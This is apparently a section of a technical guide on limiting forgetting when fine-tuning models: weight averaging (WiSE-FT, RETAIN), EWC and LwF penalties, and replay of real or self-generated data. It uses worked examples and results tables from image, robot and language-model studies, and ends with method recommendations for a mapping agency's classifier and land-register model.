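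## Keeping the model close to its starting point: weight averaging and replay

A low learning rate and an early stop keep a fine-tuned model near its pretrained state, but they can leave it undertrained on the new task. The mapping agency can also limit the damage by training as usual and then mixing the original weights back in, penalizing movement away from the original model, or adding old data to the training.

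### Averaging the weights

WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues proposed in 2021, fine-tunes a model normally and then averages every weight with its original value:

θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Here θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned weights, and α for the fine-tuned weights' share of the average, between 0 and 1. With α = 0.25, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.40 to 0.60 ends at 0.45. The result is a single network of the original size, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. With LoRA, averaging multiplies the learned correction by α.

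Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts typically gives a network that does no better than an untrained one. The same problem appears in a small network with two ReLU units. Suppose unit 1 has input and output weights of 1, and unit 2 has input and output weights of −1. The network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which is just x. A second network with the same two units in the opposite order also computes x. But the average of the two networks has only zero weights, so it outputs 0 for every input.

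Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so most units probably keep their roles. Wortsman and colleagues evaluated CLIP models at many points on the straight line between the pretrained weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁, on ImageNet and five shifted versions of it. At every point, the averaged model (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁ was at least as accurate as one would expect from using the fine-tuned model on each image with probability α and the pretrained model otherwise. Some averaged models were more accurate than both originals. Why accuracy stays high along this line is still an open question.

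Weight averaging works partly because it nearly averages the two models' scores, since a network's scores change almost linearly when its weights change little. If only the head was trained, it averages the scores exactly. An average of scores favours the more confident model. Suppose the pretrained model scores a photo of an African hospital 3 for "hospital" and 1 for "school", and the fine-tuned model scores it 2 and 2.5. The averages are 2.5 and 1.75, so the mixture is right. For a North American hospital, the pretrained model might give 1 and 1.2 and the fine-tuned model 4 and 1, and the mixture is right again. In the experiments with a trained head, the zero-shot model had the larger gap between its top two scores on shifted images, and the fine-tuned model had the larger gap on ImageNet.

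This only works if the pretrained model can already do the task to some extent. In the earlier example with three weights, the head started at zero. The model halfway between the start and end of fine-tuning would predict 0.25 where the target is 0.6 and 0.27 where the target is 0.8, worse than the fine-tuned model on both inputs. The agency should therefore start from a head built from text, or use LP-FT and average the fine-tuned network with the one that has the probe's head.

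### Choosing the mixture

The table shows accuracy in percent for two CLIP models that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet by updating all the weights. "Shifted" is the average accuracy over the five shifted versions of ImageNet.

| α | ViT-L/14, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, shifted | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
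| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 | 82.6 | 59.8 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 81.3 | 53.8 |

At α = 0.5, an equal mixture, the larger model was 4 to 6 points more accurate under shift than earlier methods and 1.6 points more accurate on ImageNet. It was also more accurate than plain fine-tuning on ImageNet, the data that fine-tuning had optimised for.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the test data. For the two CLIP models, using the best α instead raised the average of ImageNet and shifted accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Some other models need a different mixture. For a Vision Transformer pretrained on 300 million labelled photographs, α = 0.5 lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.5 points compared with plain fine-tuning. At α = 0.8, the loss was at most 0.2 points, and the model still gained 2.2 points under shift. By contrast, the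 best mixture for the LAION-2B model in ImageNet-RIB was 90% pretrained weights.

Trying another α requires another evaluation but no more training. Changing the learning rate, the number of epochs, the stopping point or the strength of a penalty on weight changes requires a new run or more checkpoints, and in these experiments none of those changes did as well as the best mixtures. The only alternative that did as well also averaged weights, by keeping a running average over the course of training.

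### Where averaging helped on images

Wortsman and colleagues also tested six shifts not derived from ImageNet. CIFAR-10.2 is another replica of CIFAR-10, iWildCam contains wildlife-camera photographs from new locations, and the first two rows cover video frames. All figures are percentages.

| Test data | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 | Gain over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | +9.0 |
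| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | +23.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | +2.1 |
| FMoW, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | +3.5 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | +6.2 |

The two largest gains from weight averaging only recovered accuracy that fine-tuning had lost. On the video frames, the zero-shot model was more accurate than the averaged model, so there was no reason to fine-tune for that use. The same was true of BASIC-L, whose accuracy on the shifted versions of ImageNet fell from 84.1% to 76.3% after fine-tuning and rose to only 83.4% after averaging.

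The FMoW result is the closest to the agency's problem. The zero-shot model performed poorly on FMoW, but averaging it equally with the fine-tuned model raised accuracy in the worst region by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy on in-distribution images by 0.3 points.

These fine-tuning sets were mostly large, but Wortsman and colleagues also trained heads on 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 images per class for seven datasets. With one image per class, the zero-shot model beat the trained head, and mixtures weighted towards the zero-shot model did best. As the number of images grew, the best mixture moved towards the trained head. On average, a suitable mixture beat both the zero-shot model and the trained head.

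They also fine-tuned all the weights of ViT-B/16 on 16 ImageNet photographs per class and averaged at α = 0.5. ImageNet accuracy rose from 68.3% for the zero-shot model to 72.4%. Accuracy also rose on two shifted test sets, by about 0.9 points on ImageNet-R and 1.5 on ImageNet-Sketch. The results don't include plain fine-tuning on the same 16,000 photographs, so they don't show how much of these gains came from averaging.

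Averaging keeps the weights closer to the pretrained model, and models that move further from it tend to lose more of their original abilities. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) measured the change in a CLIP model's weights relative to their original size. It was 0.38 after plain fine-tuning and 0.08 with WiSE-FT. Across the methods they compared, the correlation between distance and zero-shot accuracy was −0.82, and methods above 0.30 lost more than 15% of their zero-shot accuracy. Several of those methods also trained on images with tiny changes designed to fool the model, so distance may not be the only cause. The averaged model's accuracy on such images was 0%.

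### Fifty demonstrations on a robot

The clearest test of averaging with very little data comes from robotics, where Yadav and colleagues tried a version they call RETAIN. They started from a model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot arm movements. They fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard and, separately, on 100 demonstrations of putting plates in a dish rack. Each task's demonstrations came from one scene, with small changes in the objects' positions. The tests used unfamiliar backgrounds, objects and camera angles.

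They chose α from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on one unseen scene, then tested on two others without further tuning. The best value was 0.75 for whiteboard wiping after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.5 for the plates.

| Test | Earlier fine-tuning methods | RETAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Same scene as the demonstrations | about 70–80% | competitive |
| Unseen scenes, whiteboard | about 30–50% | close to 80% |
| Unseen scenes, plates | about 30–50% | over 60% |

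On average, RETAIN's success rate in new settings was about 40% higher than that of the best earlier method. The other methods included LoRA, freezing the language-model part, and mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning. RETAIN also did as well as the pretrained model on 44 other tasks, such as closing a drawer.

The evidence is limited because each evaluation had only ten trials. If each trial were scored as a success or a failure, a 50% success rate would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. Yadav and colleagues instead gave partial credit, such as 0.2 for picking up the eraser, with 1.0 for wiping off at least 90% of the text. This reduces the noise, but a score of 60% doesn't necessarily mean six complete successes in ten.

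In a simulator, lowering the learning rate was not a substitute for averaging, because it preserved more of the robot's old abilities but made it worse at the new task in unfamiliar settings. Yadav and colleagues also found that the weights followed a strongly curved path during fine-tuning. The averaged weights therefore differ from those of any checkpoint saved along the way, so averaging is not equivalent to stopping early.

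Which parts of the model are averaged may also matter. The robot model has a vision encoder, a language model and a component that produces the actions. A grid search on one simulated task varied α separately for each part. The language model's α mattered most and was best at 0.8, while the other two parts did best with their fine-tuned weights. On all three simulated tasks, averaging only the language model worked about as well as averaging everything.

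Averaging helped less when the model was pretrained on less varied data. Gains were smaller in the simulator, where the model was pretrained on 5,300 demonstrations in 117 scenes, than on the real robot, where it was pretrained on at least 76,000 in 564 scenes. To check this explanation, Yadav and colleagues repeated the plates experiment with models pretrained on 20,000 demonstrations, on 76,000, and on 76,000 plus a company's larger collection. Results in the original scene were similar, but averaging helped more in new scenes as the amount of pretraining data grew.

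In simulation, too small an α also left the robot almost unable to do the new task, and the best values were 0.7 to 0.9. When the averaged model failed on the real robot, it tended to get partway through the task, for example picking up the eraser and then dropping it on the board, or retrying the same movement repeatedly.

The agency may later want to add a second task. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned on the plates, averaged, fine-tuned the averaged model on the whiteboard, and averaged again. The final model did better on both tasks than a model trained on them in sequence with pretraining data mixed in.

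### Penalties on changes to weights and outputs

An alternative to averaging weights after training is to penalise movement away from the original weights during training. The simplest penalty adds λ·‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the current weights, θ₀ is the original weights and λ sets the penalty's strength. This penalty treats all weights alike, although some matter much more than others for the model's original abilities.

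Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) weights the penalty by importance:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ₀,i)²

F_i, the Fisher information of weight i, is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the original model assigns to its outputs on old data. It is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably change those outputs. Suppose fitting the new task requires two weights to change by a total of 1, and their Fisher information is 100 and 1. EWC moves them by about 0.01 and 0.99, for a penalty (with λ = 1) of about 0.5. Moving each by 0.5 would give a penalty of 12.6.

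Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in outputs:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ · Σ_i KL( p₀(· | x_i) ‖ p_θ(· | x_i) )

Here p₀ is the original model's prediction, p_θ is the current model's, and the x_i are the new training examples. LwF requires no old data, but it only keeps the outputs close to the original model's on inputs like the new ones.

The small network from the discussion of surgical fine-tuning illustrates the difference. Pretraining left the weight of its third input at 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the two new examples are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Neither covers the input (0, 1, 0), which the pretrained model gets right.

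| Method | (1, 0, 0); target 0.6 | (0, 0, 1); target 0.5 | (0, 1, 0); correct answer 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Averaging, α = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| LwF, equal weight on old outputs and new targets | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning with (0, 1, 0) → 0.8 replayed | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

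LwF pulls the answer for the third input back towards its old, wrong value. EWC works perfectly because the old data never varied in the third input, so that input's weight has zero importance and can change freely. Averaging looks poor because this network has to output an exact number, whereas a classifier only has to score the right category highest and can often keep a new skill even when averaging halves the change in its scores.

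In real networks, however, most weights affect both old and new tasks. In ImageNet-RIB, EWC protected the LAION-2B model much better than LwF did, but the model learned the new task somewhat less well. For robot models, *MAPS* (2026) sets the strength of a penalty on weight changes separately for each module. On a real robot arm, it raised performance by an average of 32.5% in familiar settings and 30.0% in unfamiliar ones.

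### Replaying old data

Replay mixes data from before fine-tuning into the training data, as in the last row of the table. The loss becomes L_new + λ·L_replay. For a language model, L_replay can be the ordinary next-word loss, which trains the model to reproduce the old text, or a KL penalty, which trains it to keep its predictions on that text the same as the original model's.

In the robot study, replay preserved earlier abilities but did not always improve the new task in unfamiliar scenes. Combining replay with weight averaging gave the best results in almost every test. Replay also required much more training. For the whiteboard task, Yadav and colleagues trained for 500 steps without replay and 9,999 steps when pretraining data made up one fifth of the mix. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that the right proportion of old data is hard to find because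 each candidate proportion needs its own training run and robot tests.

They instead changed the new data, rewriting robot movements as ordinary sentences and numbers. The pretrained model already assigned much higher probability to these than to the special codes that other methods use. They then fine-tuned with LoRA alone, and the resulting model kept over 85% of the original's performance on image question-answering tests. Likewise, if the agency's register format uses unusual codes, the agency could write the entries in plain words and convert them afterwards.

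Forgetting tends to be worse when fine-tuning changes a model's outputs more. In *Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on 23 mathematics datasets of equal size and measured how far its output distribution moved. The rank correlation between this shift and the average change in scores on five other tests was −0.85. When they trained on one set of problems with different solutions, the model's own correct solutions caused less forgetting than a stronger model's solutions and improved its mathematics more. Self-distillation fine-tuning uses the same idea, but it failed on their smaller models because those models wrote poor training answers. A slightly larger model from the same family wrote better ones.

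Replay can also help the model learn the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026), models with 150 million parameters were pretrained on general web text, then fine-tuned on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Replaying web text during fine-tuning lowered the loss on new examples of the target data. Without replay, matching that loss would have taken between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much target data, depending on the domain.

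With an 8-billion-parameter model, replaying general instructions improved accuracy on a web-navigation test by up to 4.5%, starting from 32.9%. Replaying general text improved question answering in Basque by up to 2%. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay may help by reducing instability in the first few training steps and by making it harder to overfit a few noisy examples.

The benefit of replay depends on how much of the target data was already used in pretraining. When three quarters of it had been, replay no longer helped and sometimes hurt. Replay also lengthens training by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of steps that use replayed data, so ρ = 0.5 doubles the number of steps.

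### Text that the model generates itself

Most developers do not publish their pretraining data, but a language model can generate text that resembles it. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text can replace the real data.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 2 million parameters on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, one after another. Without replay, the model lost each earlier skill. With replay, they saved a copy of the model before each new task and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. Training on these examples alongside the new task eliminated the forgetting.

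Next, they pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot some of the earlier text. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot more. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and self-generated text worked as well as the real pretraining data. The next-word loss on replayed text was only slightly worse.

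In the largest experiment, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Chat models rarely generate users' questions, so it is unclear how to get a representative sample of text from one. The researchers gave the model only the marker that begins a document, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as articles and program code. With the KL penalty on this text, the model kept almost all of its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge.

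The type of loss mattered more when the model had not written the replayed text. Marek and colleagues also replayed the public pretraining data of a different model, OLMo 3. The KL penalty worked as well on that data as on the model's own text. But the next-word loss made the model forget more than it did without replay, probably because it had to learn another unfamiliar kind of text at the same time. The agency should therefore use the KL penalty if it replays text that the model did not write.

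Replay also let the model train at a high learning rate with little forgetting, so it reached the same loss on the new data much sooner. Without replay, Marek and colleagues could reduce forgetting by lowering the rate, but the number of steps rose in proportion, and below a certain rate there was no further benefit. In most experiments they replayed one sequence for every four new ones, which keeps the extra work modest.

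### Spare capacity

Replay cannot prevent forgetting if the network has no capacity left for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. By those estimates, a network with 6 million parameters could hold at most about 3 megabytes.

They pretrained two models of this size on mostly English text, one on about 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish with the KL penalty. The first improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The second got worse in English as it improved in Spanish. A stronger penalty preserved its English but kept it from reaching the target loss in Spanish. When they pretrained networks of different sizes to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less.

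Limited capacity is a second possible explanation, besides growing sensitivity to weight changes, for the overtraining that Springer and colleagues found. It could matter in practice because some small models are trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. If a small model keeps forgetting despite replay, the agency should try a larger one from the same family.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and at least tens of millions of tokens of new data. The agency's 300 reports contain far less information, so model capacity is less likely to be a constraint. But none of the experiments show whether replay prevents overfitting on a few hundred examples.

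### Which method to use

The methods differ in what they need and in which problem they address.

| Method | What it needs | Extra compute | New task, familiar conditions | New task, shifted conditions | Earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Original weights and a working head | One evaluation per α | Similar or slightly better in most image tests | Large gains on images and robots | Preserved in the robot tests |
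| EWC | Original weights and old data to estimate importance | A pass over old data | Can learn less | Mixed results | Protected if the old data are representative |
| LwF | Original model | Its outputs on the new examples | Little change | Little help in ImageNet-RIB | Protected mainly on inputs like the new ones |
| Replay of old or similar data | The data, plus the original model for a KL penalty | More training steps | Sometimes better | Not reliably better | Strong protection if capacity allows |
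| Self-generated replay | A model that can generate text | Generating text, plus more training steps | Allows faster learning | Not tested | As good as real data in small models |

Averaging is the obvious first choice for the land-use classifier because it needs no old images and the agency already has the starting and fine-tuned weights. An image classifier cannot generate its own replay data, but if the agency also wants to preserve the model's other abilities, it could apply a KL penalty on public photographs.

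The agency should test α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 on the images from Kenya and Ghana. Including 0 and 1 shows whether averaging beats both the starting model and the fine-tuned one. The agency should keep 0.5 unless another value is clearly better, because small differences on so few images are mostly noise.

For the language model that fills in the land register, the agency should first find a safe learning rate. If the model still exceeds the forgetting budget, the agency can add self-generated text with a KL penalty, starting with one replayed sequence for every four new ones. It can also average the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, as Yadav and colleagues did, which requires no further training. WiSE-FT's original tests of this averaging covered only image classifiers, so the agency should check both the register entries and the general tests at each mixing weight α.
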